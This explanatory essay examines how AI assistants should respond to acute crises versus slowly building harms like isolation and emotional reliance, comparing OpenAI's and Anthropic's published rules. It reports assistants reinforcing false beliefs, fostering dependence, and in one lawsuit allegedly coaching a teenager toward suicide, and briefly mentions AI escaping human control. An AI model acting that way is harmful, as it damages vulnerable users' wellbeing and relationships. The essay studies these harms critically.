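# Acute and slow-accumulating harms: when should an AI assistant intervene?

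## What separates an acute harm from one that builds up slowly?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that converses in ordinary language and helps people with all kinds of problems, from a spreadsheet to a quarrel with a sister. Some of those problems are dangerous. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimated, from figures published by ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. Companies prepare their assistants to give the number of a crisis line, withhold details that would help someone die and, in a few cases, alert another person.

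Other harms build up over months. A user sees less of her friends, stops trusting her own judgment, or becomes more and more certain of something false, and someone reading the messages one at a time would not find a single one that caused the change. It is harder to decide whether and when an assistant should intervene in these cases than in an emergency.

An acute harm is a serious harm likely to occur within minutes to days, usually involving an event with a specific date, such as a suicide attempt or a heart attack. A slow harm builds up over many interactions, each of which may be harmless on its own. A person's trajectory is the course of their use of the assistant over many messages or conversations. An intervention is anything the assistant or its maker does out of concern for that person, from a passing remark to a call to a relative.

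*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how acceptable replies can add up. Someone keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress and offers a plausible reading of events. But over many sessions the assistant keeps confirming the same story, in terms it has learned the user will accept, and the user finds it harder to consider other readings. Li and colleagues caution that people often ask for advice because they want to change, so a change in the user doesn't by itself show harm. Anyone who claims that a slow harm has occurred must also identify the bad outcome.

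Disaster planners have used a similar division for years. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* lists earthquakes and chemical explosions as sudden-onset disasters, and drought, sea-level rise and epidemic disease as slow-onset ones. An epidemic develops slowly across a country but can harm a patient quickly, so the speed of a harm depends partly on who is being harmed.

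### Five properties

Speed alone is not enough to distinguish acute harms from slow ones. Psychologists have used several scales to study how people judge risk since 1978, when Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues had people rate thirty activities and technologies, among them handguns, skiing and vaccinations, on nine characteristics. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the exercise online with a few dozen Americans in *What makes risk acceptable?*. The scales include how voluntary a risk is, how soon it strikes, how well the people exposed to it understand it and how far they can control it. In the original study, involuntary risks tended to be new, delayed and poorly understood. In the repeat, voluntariness was more closely related to dread, the gut fear of a catastrophe. The repeat's sample is too small to say much about how attitudes have changed, but the characteristics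 evidently do not always group together in the same way.

For harms that involve an assistant, five properties do most of the work:

- speed of onset, or how long the damage takes to arrive;
- reversibility, or whether the person can get back what she lost, and at what cost;
- whether there is an identifiable event;
- how easily anyone can trace the cause;
- whether the person has accepted the risk, which requires that she knew about it.

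A suicide attempt happens quickly, on a particular date, and may be impossible to undo. Growing isolation is gradual, often reversible and hard to date. Its causes are tangled, and the person chose most of the steps that led to it. These are the typical cases, but the features don't always occur together, so a single scale from "acute" to "slow" may not fit every harm.

Harms differ in how suddenly they happen, how long their causes take to build up, and whether they can be reversed, and these differences don't always go together. A heart attack is sudden and can be dated, but its causes may go back decades. A severe allergic reaction is just as sudden and may leave no lasting damage if someone has adrenaline to hand. Slow harms also vary in how reversible they are. A rusty skill tends to come back with practice, but a man who spends half a year becoming convinced that his wife is plotting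 against him, and then leaves her, may not get the marriage back.

A harm that builds up slowly can still surface at a specific time. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss the closure of Soulmate, an AI companion app. Users described the closure as the loss of a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. The distress came when the app shut down, after users had grown attached over time.

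How easily a cause can be traced depends on who is looking. Li and colleagues point out that if a user becomes more isolated while using an assistant, her use may be contributing to the isolation, responding to it, or both, and she is badly placed to tell which. Researchers who randomly assign hundreds of people to use an assistant or go without can find out whether it increases isolation across the group, but not whether it increased hers.

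People who use general-purpose assistants may take on a risk they never agreed to. A mountaineer, by contrast, knows roughly what risks she is taking, and someone who downloads a companion app has at least decided to seek company. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that emotional support from assistants commonly starts by accident. A worker asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague it is addressed to, gets a warm reply, and comes back sooner the next time. She chose to get help with an email, but no one asked her whether she wanted to rely on the assistant for emotional support.

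These properties matter separately because each supports a different response, and one slow harm can have all of them. If the damage can't be undone, the assistant has reason to act early. If nobody can trace the cause, it has reason to be modest about what it tells the user, and if she has knowingly accepted the risk, it has reason to leave her alone.

### Three cases that share a name

People use "slow harm" and its relatives for at least three different things, which call for different responses.

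Some slow harms end in a crisis. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, reports that families of people harmed by chatbots describe weeks of mounting reliance, withdrawal, lost sleep and growing grandiosity, sometimes ending with a call to the emergency services. They rarely describe a single catastrophic reply. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His father, Matthew Raine (2025), told a US Senate hearing that ChatGPT had begun as a homework helper, became his son's confidant and ended as a "suicide coach". The family had believed it was a study tool and found the conversations about a week after his death. Adam's parents are suing OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). If their account is right, the harm built up over months and became acute at the end. Rules written for emergencies would apply to such a case, but perhaps only late in its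 course.

To describe what happens between an assistant and its users, Li and colleagues borrow the word "accumulative" from Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which compares two hypotheses about how AI might destroy civilisation or permanently cripple it. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt, for instance when a system far more capable than people escapes their control. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse. The term is useful for harms that build up to a crisis, but it fits harms that simply continue much less well, because Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis also ends with a triggering event.

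In the second case, a slow harm never becomes a crisis. A translator who has relied on machine drafts for years may find she can no longer write a clean page without them. A man's social circle may shrink to a size he can live with and stay there. A rule that responds only to emergencies would never apply to either of them. Shi and colleagues report a possible early stage of this kind of harm. In a study run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned to personal topics, the preference for discussing personal matters with a human fell by 10.3 per cent and the preference for discussing them with an AI rose by 11.6 per cent. Preferences barely changed among those assigned to non-personal topics. The study measured stated preferences, so it can't show that anyone's friendships suffered.

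In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that long-term harms differ in kind from harms done by a single reply, because long use may alter the feelings by which a person would notice that something was wrong. That could well be true of some people, but it is hard to test, because a user's report that she is happy would not be evidence for or against it.

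The third case is an effect that is small for each person but large across millions. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity, to give up AI assistants for one day or two weeks. Loneliness fell further in the two-week group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. Few individuals would notice a change that small. But if a very large number of people each become slightly lonelier, more of them may become seriously lonely than in any small high-risk group, a pattern familiar from public health. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) similarly suggests that effects on friendships and social networks may show only over long periods and at large scale.

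An assistant can't do much about such an effect by intervening in one conversation, since there is no particular user to worry about. The remedy, if there is one, is for the company to change the product's design for everybody, such as how warm the assistant is by default or how readily it suggests asking a colleague.

### The intervention ladder

Having decided to do something, an assistant or its maker can do very different amounts. Public health officials face the same choice, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health*, a British report of 2007, proposed an "intervention ladder" for thinking about it. In a later guide for decision makers the Nuffield Council on Bioethics puts doing nothing at the bottom and removing choice altogether at the top. A version for AI assistants might run like this, from the least intrusive step to the most:

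1. Adjust the tone, for example by flattering less or sounding less like a partner.
2. Name a pattern: "You've asked me about this every night this week."
3. Suggest a break, or some other source of support.
4. Refuse part of a request while helping with the rest.
5. Give crisis resources, such as a helpline number.
6. Pass the conversation to a person at the company for review.
7. Contact a third party, such as a relative or the emergency services.

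The order is rough. A helpline number is easy to ignore, so it arguably belongs below a refusal. Contact with a third party is also less intrusive when the user has arranged it herself. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature to connect people who are thinking of suicide with someone they can turn to. NPR noted that setting it up may be hard for a person already in crisis.

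Changing tone is the least intrusive way to intervene, in the sense that the user still gets everything she asked for. But she may never learn that the assistant changed its tone, in which case she can't object. Telling her about the pattern is blunter and more honest.

*A balanced intervention ladder* (2015) objects that the original Nuffield ladder treats every intervention as reducing autonomy, and proposes a two-sided ladder on which some interventions add to it. For example, a user may well gain autonomy from hearing that she has asked permission for every purchase this month. *Snakes and ladders* rejects the ladder model outright as likely to produce poor decisions. For assistants, the ladder is worth keeping as a ranking of how much each step intrudes, but the lowest step is not necessarily the best one.

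### Thresholds and mistakes

Each level of intervention needs its own threshold of evidence or severity. A mild suspicion may be enough for the assistant to stop flattering a user, but calling the user's mother would require much stronger evidence.

Wherever the threshold sits, there will be mistakes. A false positive is a case that the system flags although the harm is absent. Nguyen and colleagues' study shows how easily that could happen. They examined 114 conversations that adults had donated from two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, and looked separately for signs of overreliance and for harm. Signs such as deferring to the AI's judgment or struggling to disengage turned up in 63.2 per cent of the conversations. Visible harm turned up in 10.5 per cent. A system that treated every sign as a case would therefore be wrong most of the time, at least about harm that shows in the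 text. (The terms vary here. Emotional reliance, as a safety concern, means attachment to an assistant at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Nguyen and colleagues use "reliance" for any turning to an AI for comfort and keep "overreliance" for the compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing sort.)

The base rate is the share of people in a population who have a condition, and the positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real. When the base rate is low, even a careful detector can produce mostly false positives, because far more people don't have the condition than do. The base rates here may be very low. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, found severe potential for what it calls disempowerment, such as leading users into a distorted view of reality, in fewer than one conversation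 in a thousand. But that figure is a share of conversations, while a slow harm builds up in a person, and one troubled user may account for hundreds of conversations.

In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compare a user who mentions depressive thoughts in one session with a user whose mentions form a trend over many sessions. They argue that the trend gives a fuller picture of the risk than any single session can.

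### An invented user

Teresa is a hypothetical user, and little about her is unusual. She is 36, plans deliveries for a furniture company and lives alone. In January she starts using a general-purpose assistant at work for spreadsheets and emails to drivers. She has perhaps five conversations a week with it, all during office hours.

In February a woman asks an AI assistant to soften a message to a colleague who talked over her in a meeting, and adds that she has been angry all day. The reply is kind, and the message is better than she would have written herself. By March she also uses the assistant in the evenings, asking what to cook, whether a coat is worth the money, and how to answer her sister's invitation without sounding cold.

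In April she skips her Thursday choir practice twice and mentions that talking to the assistant is less effort after a long day. By May she consults it before most decisions, and the only people she still mentions are colleagues. In June her manager offers her a team leader's job. She discusses the offer only with the assistant, over three evenings, and turns it down. By then she has about forty conversations a week with it, some after midnight.

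She never mentions wanting to die or asks for anything dangerous. Each reply is sensible on its own, and some are better than a tired friend would have given. A reviewer who read any one of the conversations would find nothing to flag.

Judged by the five properties, Teresa's case is slow and has no obvious event, unless the job counts as one. Most of it looks reversible, since the choir would have her back, but the promotion has gone to someone else. She accepted each step and never considered their combined effect. So far this is a slow harm without a crisis, if it is a harm at all, and we can't tell from the record whether one is coming. The cause is also unclear, because her closest friend moved to another city in March, and Teresa might have been just as lonely by June without an assistant.

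## What do assistant makers tell their models to do?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules about slow harm. In October 2025 OpenAI told its models to avoid language and behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company gave that instruction the highest of its five ranks. Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether a user's reliance on it is good for them. But the models may do less about slow harms than about emergencies, the evidence they need is vaguer, and OpenAI's procedures for bringing in another person are all meant for emergencies.

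OpenAI calls its rulebook the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Models learn from more than these documents. OpenAI acknowledges that the public Spec may leave out details, and Anthropic may give Claude further guidelines on subjects such as medical advice. Other companies have rulebooks too. Microsoft published one in September 2026, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

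### How OpenAI ranks its instructions

A model may get conflicting instructions from OpenAI, from a developer who has built a product on it, and from the person typing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) resolves these conflicts with a chain of command, in which every instruction has a level of authority and higher levels override lower ones:

- **Root:** rules that come only from the Spec and that nobody can override.
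- **System:** rules that OpenAI sets and can vary, for instance by product or by the user's age.
- **Developer:** instructions from the company whose product the user has opened, plus some defaults that this company can change.
- **User:** instructions from the user, plus defaults that she can change by saying so.
- **Guideline:** defaults that context alone can change. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

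OpenAI puts as many instructions as it can at the lowest level to avoid paternalism. It reserves the root level for rules it thinks nearly everyone needs, most of which are prohibitions. If two root-level rules conflict, it tells the model to default to doing nothing.

A protection's rank determines who can switch it off. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives truthfulness and objectivity as examples of user-level defaults. These are the defaults most likely to keep a false belief from becoming entrenched, but a user can override them by explicitly asking the model to take a different factual stance. OpenAI reasons that an explicit request at least keeps the change visible. That is a fair defence when a user wants a debating partner, but a weaker one when a user has spent two months losing patience with being contradicted and tells the assistant to stop arguing.

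Protection against lost skills depends even more on who gives the instructions. In one Model Spec example, a developer has told the model to tutor a ninth-grade student in maths by giving hints without the solution. If the student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, it should keep giving hints. A student who takes the same homework to a general-purpose assistant may simply get the answer, because no developer has told the model to withhold it.

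### Emergencies

OpenAI's rule on imminent real-world harm is at root level, which means developers can't override it. The maker of a recipe app, for example, can't instruct the model to ignore a user who is choking. Once the model has enough reason to think someone is in danger, OpenAI wants it to warn them, give safety advice and point them to emergency services or other help. If the conversation isn't clearly heading towards harm, the model should wait for enough evidence before it steps in or asks questions.

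The Spec illustrates the rule with two examples. Unstable scaffolding puts workers in immediate danger, so the assistant should raise it. An unattended pan in a kitchen is a minor hazard, which the assistant may mention but doesn't have to. OpenAI gives no numerical threshold for "sufficient", but the examples suggest that it depends on both how bad and how likely the outcome is.

An assistant can sensibly wait for a warning sign if one will appear in a single conversation, early enough to act on. A user who describes chest pain spreading to his arm gives that sign in one sentence. But Teresa, the delivery planner who drifted away from her choir and her friends, never gives one. Each of her conversations shows a minor concern at worst, so a model that waits for something more serious might still not have intervened by June.

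A second root-level rule forbids the model to encourage self-harm. In October 2025 OpenAI extended this rule to signs of delusion and mania. According to the release notes, the model should acknowledge a user's feelings without reinforcing beliefs that are inaccurate or could harm the user. The extension covers some slow harm, since a delusion can take weeks to form, but the model has to recognise the delusion first. A man who suspects that his wife is hiding something may be right, and on the first evening his messages may look like those of any worried husband. Until his suspicion looks like a delusion, only the ordinary defaults on truthfulness and flattery protect him.

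Most conversations about mental health are not emergencies, and OpenAI's guidance on them is at user level, which means a user can adjust it. By default, the model should be willing to talk, take the person's feelings seriously, give accurate information and suggest professional help where appropriate. Users can't change the rule against encouraging self-harm.

OpenAI doesn't let the model contact other people on its own initiative, whatever the danger. If a user has fallen out with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say but should never message the colleague itself. It must keep to the tasks and permissions the user has agreed to, even if going beyond them seems to be in her best interest. OpenAI also forbids it to act as an enforcer of laws or morality. The model therefore can't take the top step of the intervention ladder, contacting a third party, which OpenAI reserves for itself.

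### Isolation and emotional reliance

OpenAI's section "Respect real-world ties", added in October 2025, applies whether or not a person treats the assistant as a companion. Its examples deal with emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. Because the section is root-level, neither a developer nor a user can instruct the model to make a lonely user more dependent.

So OpenAI's rules on acute and slow harm differ in what they require of the model, not in rank. The emergency rule gives the model something to do when it sees danger, while the rule on real-world ties, at least as the release notes summarise it, mostly keeps the model from making the harm worse. Suppose Teresa mentions that she skipped choir because talking to the assistant is less effort. If the assistant replies that it will always be there for her, it breaks the rule. If it answers kindly and asks whether she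 misses singing, it follows the rule well. If it just answers her next question about dinner and never mentions choir, it has probably done nothing wrong under the rule, even though she is no better off.

In its account of the Spec, OpenAI also commits to optimising replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does her no good. This is arguably a more useful safeguard against slow harm than any single reply, since it concerns what the company trains the model to do for everybody. It is also hard for an outsider to check, because time that benefits a user and time that doesn't look the same in a usage log, and the company decides which is which. OpenAI does at least test its models for emotional reliance, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

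A model may not know enough to apply the rule correctly. OpenAI concedes that the assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or what they will do with its answer. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the product keeps only the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts those are. The newest messages are usually the ones that matter in an emergency, but the only evidence of a slow harm may come from comparing them with messages from months earlier.

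### The October 2026 rewrite

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the whole Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to what people intend. The new version rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command essentially unchanged and the philosophy much the same as in the previous version. But he noticed that when OpenAI explains what the root level is for, it now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law, which he thought was a change for the worse.

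For slow harm, the most important additions concern human agency. OpenAI wants the model to strengthen people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves" (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). These additions are defaults. They apply more directly than the older rules to someone like Teresa, who by May consults the assistant before most decisions. An assistant that follows them could ask what she thinks of the coat before giving its own opinion.

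In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI takes up the harder problem of a user whose present wishes differ from her considered ones. The model shouldn't aim only at her immediate approval, because it would then fail to help where she most needs it. Nor should it privately decide what she "really" wants, since that would replace her judgement with its own. It should instead consider how she might respond to relevant information or a chance to think things over, and it may raise these points with her. It shouldn't treat its guess about her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

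OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may regret sending. It is a good example of a choice that deserves a pause, but an easy one, because there is a single message and the assistant can intervene just before the user sends it. Teresa has no such moment until the job offer arrives, and by then she has been making decisions with the assistant for months. Mowshowitz complains more broadly that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. This complaint applies with some force to slow harm, where nearly every case is difficult.

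The rewrite also contains new rules on memory that directly affect whether an assistant may act on a person's trajectory. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the main ones. The model should not use or mention information from earlier conversations merely because it is available. It should weigh the benefit against the risks, including that the information is out of date or that the model has misread it. It should also keep what a user said separate from what it has inferred about her, and in sensitive matters state its assumption or ask.

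These rules allow an assistant to name a pattern if it does so carefully. It could tell Teresa that she has mentioned missing choir twice and ask whether she plans to go back. It would have much less basis for telling her that she is becoming isolated, since she never said so and might have joined a running club without mentioning it. The rules also affect the lowest step of the ladder, a quiet change of tone. According to Cornelißen, the model should answer fully and correctly when a user asks how it has used what it knows about her. If she asks whether it has become cooler because of her late-night messages, it should tell her.

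OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so ChatGPT may not always behave as described here. OpenAI usually aims for the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of the present. It attributes the remaining gap to training, which may lag behind a new rule, accidentally teach something contrary to it, or produce the right answers for reasons that fail in a new situation. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of test scenarios intended to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible, with a few examples each. Short scenarios are better suited to testing a rule about scaffolding than one about reliance that grows over six months.

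### Stricter rules for teenagers

In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, to treat teenagers as neither small children nor adults, and to be clear about what teenagers can expect. The model should take extra care with subjects including suicide, eating disorders, romantic roleplay and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. When the risk is imminent, it should urge the teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis line.

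Under the rule on imminent harm, the model should wait for sufficient signal before intervening with adults. For teenagers, OpenAI wants prevention and early intervention once a credible risk appears, and the model should encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults. OpenAI thus accepts for teenagers much of the interference it is reluctant to allow for adults. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed a draft, supports more protection for younger users and argues that young people need human interaction to develop properly. Teenagers have also had less practice at judging how a habit will harm them, so the objection to paternalism is weaker for them, though it still applies.

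In August 2026 OpenAI revised the Spec again to clarify how an assistant should relate to teenagers, which suggests the first version left some of this unclear. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens extensively and found that it failed in five key areas, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

Stricter rules for teenagers also require OpenAI to know which users are teenagers. When it published the principles, the company was beginning to introduce a model that predicts a user's age. If the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI applies the under-18 rules and lets adults prove their age. Some adults will therefore be treated as teenagers until they do. OpenAI evidently considers this acceptable, and the burden is modest because adults can correct the mistake. An adult wrongly flagged as isolated would have a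 harder time disproving it.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic relies less on rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith compare guiding a model by clear rules with relying on its judgement. Rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to argue around. But they can't cover every situation, and a model that follows them rigidly may defeat their purpose. Good judgement adapts better but is less predictable and harder to evaluate. The constitution generally favours judgement, and reserves rules mainly for cases where errors would have severe consequences, judgement may be unreliable, or the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation.

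Danger to life meets the first condition, and the constitution's rule for it is close to fixed. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, whatever the operator (the business that builds a product on Claude) has instructed. If a bank confines Claude to questions about accounts and a customer writes that he has taken an overdose, Claude should still tell him where to get help.

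Anthropic leaves reliance and isolation to Claude's judgement, guided by reflective endorsement. Under this test, reliance is acceptable if the person would approve of it after thinking it over. The test covers both lost skills and emotional reliance. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, in which case Claude can just supply it. If she has mentioned that she wants to become a better programmer, just supplying the code may do her a disservice. If she relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to.

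Anthropic also has a reason for not writing a stricter rule. Askell and Carlsmith argue that if Claude were trained to follow the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" even when the advice didn't serve the user, it might come to see itself as something that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. That attitude could then spread to quite different situations. They present this as Anthropic's current understanding of how training generalises, and the constitution cites no experiment for it. Still, the example points to a real problem with simple rules for slow harm. A user who is told to try therapy every time she mentions a bad day will soon stop reading the suggestion, and may then miss it when she needs it.

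OpenAI treats the concern about reliance as a rule that ranks above the user's requests and limits how the model may satisfy them. Anthropic treats it largely as part of being helpful, because Askell and Carlsmith define helpfulness to include care for a person's deeper interests, and distinguish it from pleasing the person or naively following instructions. They also want Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. These aims sometimes conflict. For example, Teresa has decided not to go back to choir, though going back may be in her deeper interest.

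The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) argued that Anthropic, by leaving the model to balance competing principles, hasn't specified what it should do when they conflict. Anthropic would presumably reply that no one could specify the right answer in advance for every lonely user, and it openly accepts some loss of predictability. Still, the objection is stronger for slow harm than for emergencies. A tester can pose as a bank customer who has taken an overdose and see whether Claude refers him to emergency services, but if Claude says nothing to Teresa in June, two careful reviewers could disagree about whether it judged well.

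### What happens outside the conversation

A company can do things it doesn't allow its model to do. OpenAI points out that the Spec covers only the model, and that the product also includes memory, monitoring and usage policy enforcement. Several of these other parts are meant for users in danger, and each has its own trigger.

The mildest intervention is a change of model. In 2025 OpenAI used an automatic router to send the parts of a conversation that showed acute distress to its slower reasoning models. After training its faster model, GPT-5 Instant, to handle those parts equally well, it began sending them to that model instead. According to the release notes, ChatGPT would tell a user which model was active if she asked. Most people would never notice the switch, and it does them very little harm if the system is mistaken.

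ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), goes much further. An adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify her contact, encourages her to get in touch first, and suggests how to begin. A small team of trained reviewers then reviews the case. If they agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm has come up in a worrying way and asking them to check in. The message doesn't quote the chat.

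The design deals with several of the usual objections to contacting a third party. The user chooses the contact, can remove them, and gets a warning before anything is sent. A person also checks the automated assessment. OpenAI tries to finish each review within an hour and admits that a notification may not always reflect what the user is going through. An hour is about right for a suicidal crisis, but that speed is irrelevant to someone like Teresa, who stopped going to choir in April. Even if she had named her sister as her trusted contact, her sister would not have been notified.

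Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive alerts if the teenager shows signs of acute distress. This trigger is broader than the one for adult users, which is limited to self-harm, but both are meant for crises. A fifteen-year-old who calmly spent every evening with ChatGPT and saw no one would apparently not trigger an alert, although the under-18 principles would give the model reason to encourage her to see her friends.

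The most intrusive measure is referral to the police. OpenAI uses automated monitoring to look for violations of its usage policies, and after human review it may refer a case to law enforcement if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. The model takes no part in that decision. The policy reasonably leaves out slow harms, since few people would want them to lead to a call to the police. But there is no milder procedure in which a trained person reviews a user's last three months of conversations and considers whether someone should say something to her. The closest measure OpenAI describes is suggesting a break, in some situations, after extended use.

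### The rules compared

The table uses the October 2025 text for OpenAI's rules on emergencies, self-harm, mental health and real-world ties. Where it gives a later date, it uses the text from that date.

| Harm | Rule | Authority level | Trigger | Permitted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger to someone | OpenAI: prevent imminent real-world harm | Root | Sufficient signal that a person is in danger | Warn, give safety advice, point to emergency help; contact no one |
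| Self-harm, delusions, mania | OpenAI: do not encourage them | Root | Expressions of distress or ungrounded beliefs | Acknowledge feelings, withhold dangerous help, do not reinforce the belief |
| Other mental health difficulties | OpenAI: support the user in talking about them | User | The subject comes up | Listen, inform, suggest professional help where it fits |
| Isolation and emotional reliance | OpenAI: respect real-world ties | Root | The assistant's own words or behaviour could contribute to either | Avoid such language, support the user's other relationships |
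| Choices the user may regret | OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz (October 2026): help the user reflect | Default, for the guidance on human agency | She might choose differently with more information or thought | Raise the point, leave the decision to her |
| Risks to users aged 13 to 17 | OpenAI: under-18 principles (December 2025) | Hard rule | A credible risk | Intervene early, offer safer alternatives, encourage contact with trusted adults |
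| Risk to life | Askell and Carlsmith: refer to emergency services | Operators cannot override it | Someone's life is at risk | Give a referral or basic safety information |
| Unhealthy reliance or isolation | Askell and Carlsmith: reflective endorsement | Claude's judgement | Reason to think the user would not endorse it | Help in a way that serves her longer-term interests, encourage other support |
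| Possible suicide risk in an adult | OpenAI: Trusted Contact (May 2026) | Product feature, which the user must switch on | Automated detection, then reviewers who agree | Notify the chosen contact, without chat details |
| Acute distress in a teenager | OpenAI: parental alerts | Product feature, for linked accounts | Signs of acute distress | Alert the parent or guardian |
| Serious physical harm or danger to the public | OpenAI: police referral | Company policy | Automated detection, then human review that finds an imminent threat or severe public risk | Refer the case to law enforcement |

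## Why do crises trigger action when slow harms mostly do not?

Companies may put emergencies first because emergencies deserve priority, or because they are easier to notice. Either reason would explain why companies act less on slow harms, but only the first would justify it.

Suppose OpenAI could measure slow harm perfectly and knew how isolated each user was becoming and how much the assistant had contributed. Some reasons for putting crises first would still hold, and those justify the practice. Others would disappear, which suggests that they only explain it.

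### What justifies putting crises first

The best reason for giving crises priority is probably that death is irreversible. An assistant that misses a suicidal user tonight may not get another chance, but one that says nothing to Teresa in April can still ask about choir in May. This reason applies to slow harms only where the damage is also permanent, as it may be for the man who leaves his wife over a false belief. It applies fully to slow harms that end in suicide, but no one knows in advance which ones will.

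Delay also does more harm in an emergency. An hour matters a great deal after an overdose. When harm builds slowly, waiting a week usually makes little difference and brings more evidence; for example, Teresa might go back to choir on Thursday. But this justifies waiting only one week. An assistant that reasons the same way every week will never act, because each week's delay seems to do little harm.

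A person in crisis may not be choosing freely. He may be drunk, psychotic or in too much pain to consider alternatives, so someone who stops him may be doing what he would want in a clearer state of mind. Teresa is sober, employed and able to explain why she would rather stay in. Her choices deserve more deference, though they may be less independent than they look. Li and colleagues, drawing on research into social media, point out that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies, so her continued use doesn't prove that she had a settled preference to begin with.

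People can also have few options and still be able to choose among them. For *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), Vecchione, Ye and colleagues interviewed 18 American adults who already used general-purpose assistants for emotional support, and followed some of them over several months. Many worried about becoming dependent on the assistants but kept using them anyway. One couldn't afford $200 for therapy or even an online service's reduced rate. Others didn't want to wear out their friends. People in that position need better options, and it would be odd to treat them as incapable of deciding.

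Another reason is that people broadly agree on what to do in a crisis. Few would object to an assistant giving a suicidal user the number of a crisis line. There is no such agreed response to a shrinking social life or a hardening belief, and responses that sound sensible can fail. Li and colleagues note evidence from social media that showing people an opposing view doesn't necessarily help, and they warn against making an assistant confrontational whenever a conversation becomes repetitive. Even if the assistant could measure perfectly how much lonelier Teresa has become, it still wouldn't know what to say to her, though research might provide an answer.

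Finally, a user who is given a crisis number they don't need loses only a few seconds and perhaps feels misunderstood. This justifies a low threshold for giving the number, but the downside depends on the intervention, not on whether the harm is acute or slow. Asking Teresa whether she misses singing also has little downside, while calling the police has a serious one even in an emergency, especially for a person they visit by mistake. So the small downside gives an assistant as much reason to ask a gentle question about a slow harm as to offer a helpline, and companies that require the helpline but leave the question optional need some other reason for doing so.

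Together these reasons make a good case for acting faster and more forcefully in a crisis, but they don't justify never looking for slow harm.

### Trajectory neglect

Li and colleagues (October 2026) attribute that failure to what they call trajectory neglect. They define it as underestimating harms that depend on a history of use because safety work prioritises vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. They trace this neglect to three sources.

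One reason is that crises are more striking and easier to observe. An evaluator can copy a dangerous reply, show it to colleagues and check whether the next version of the model still produces it. A gradual loss of confidence is harder to document, and even the user may have no record of when it began. A participant in the study by Vecchione and colleagues couldn't remember how the habit of confiding in a chatbot had started, and noticed it only when one of the conversations became upsetting.

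The second is attribution, since a user's isolation may be a cause of her heavy use as well as a result of it. The third is measurement. An evaluator needs only a target behaviour and a scoring rule to grade a reply, but researchers measuring a change in a person must choose an outcome, a starting point, a length of time and the size of change that matters. The average may hide a group of users who are doing badly, but researchers who check many groups will sometimes find one that appears to be doing badly only by chance.

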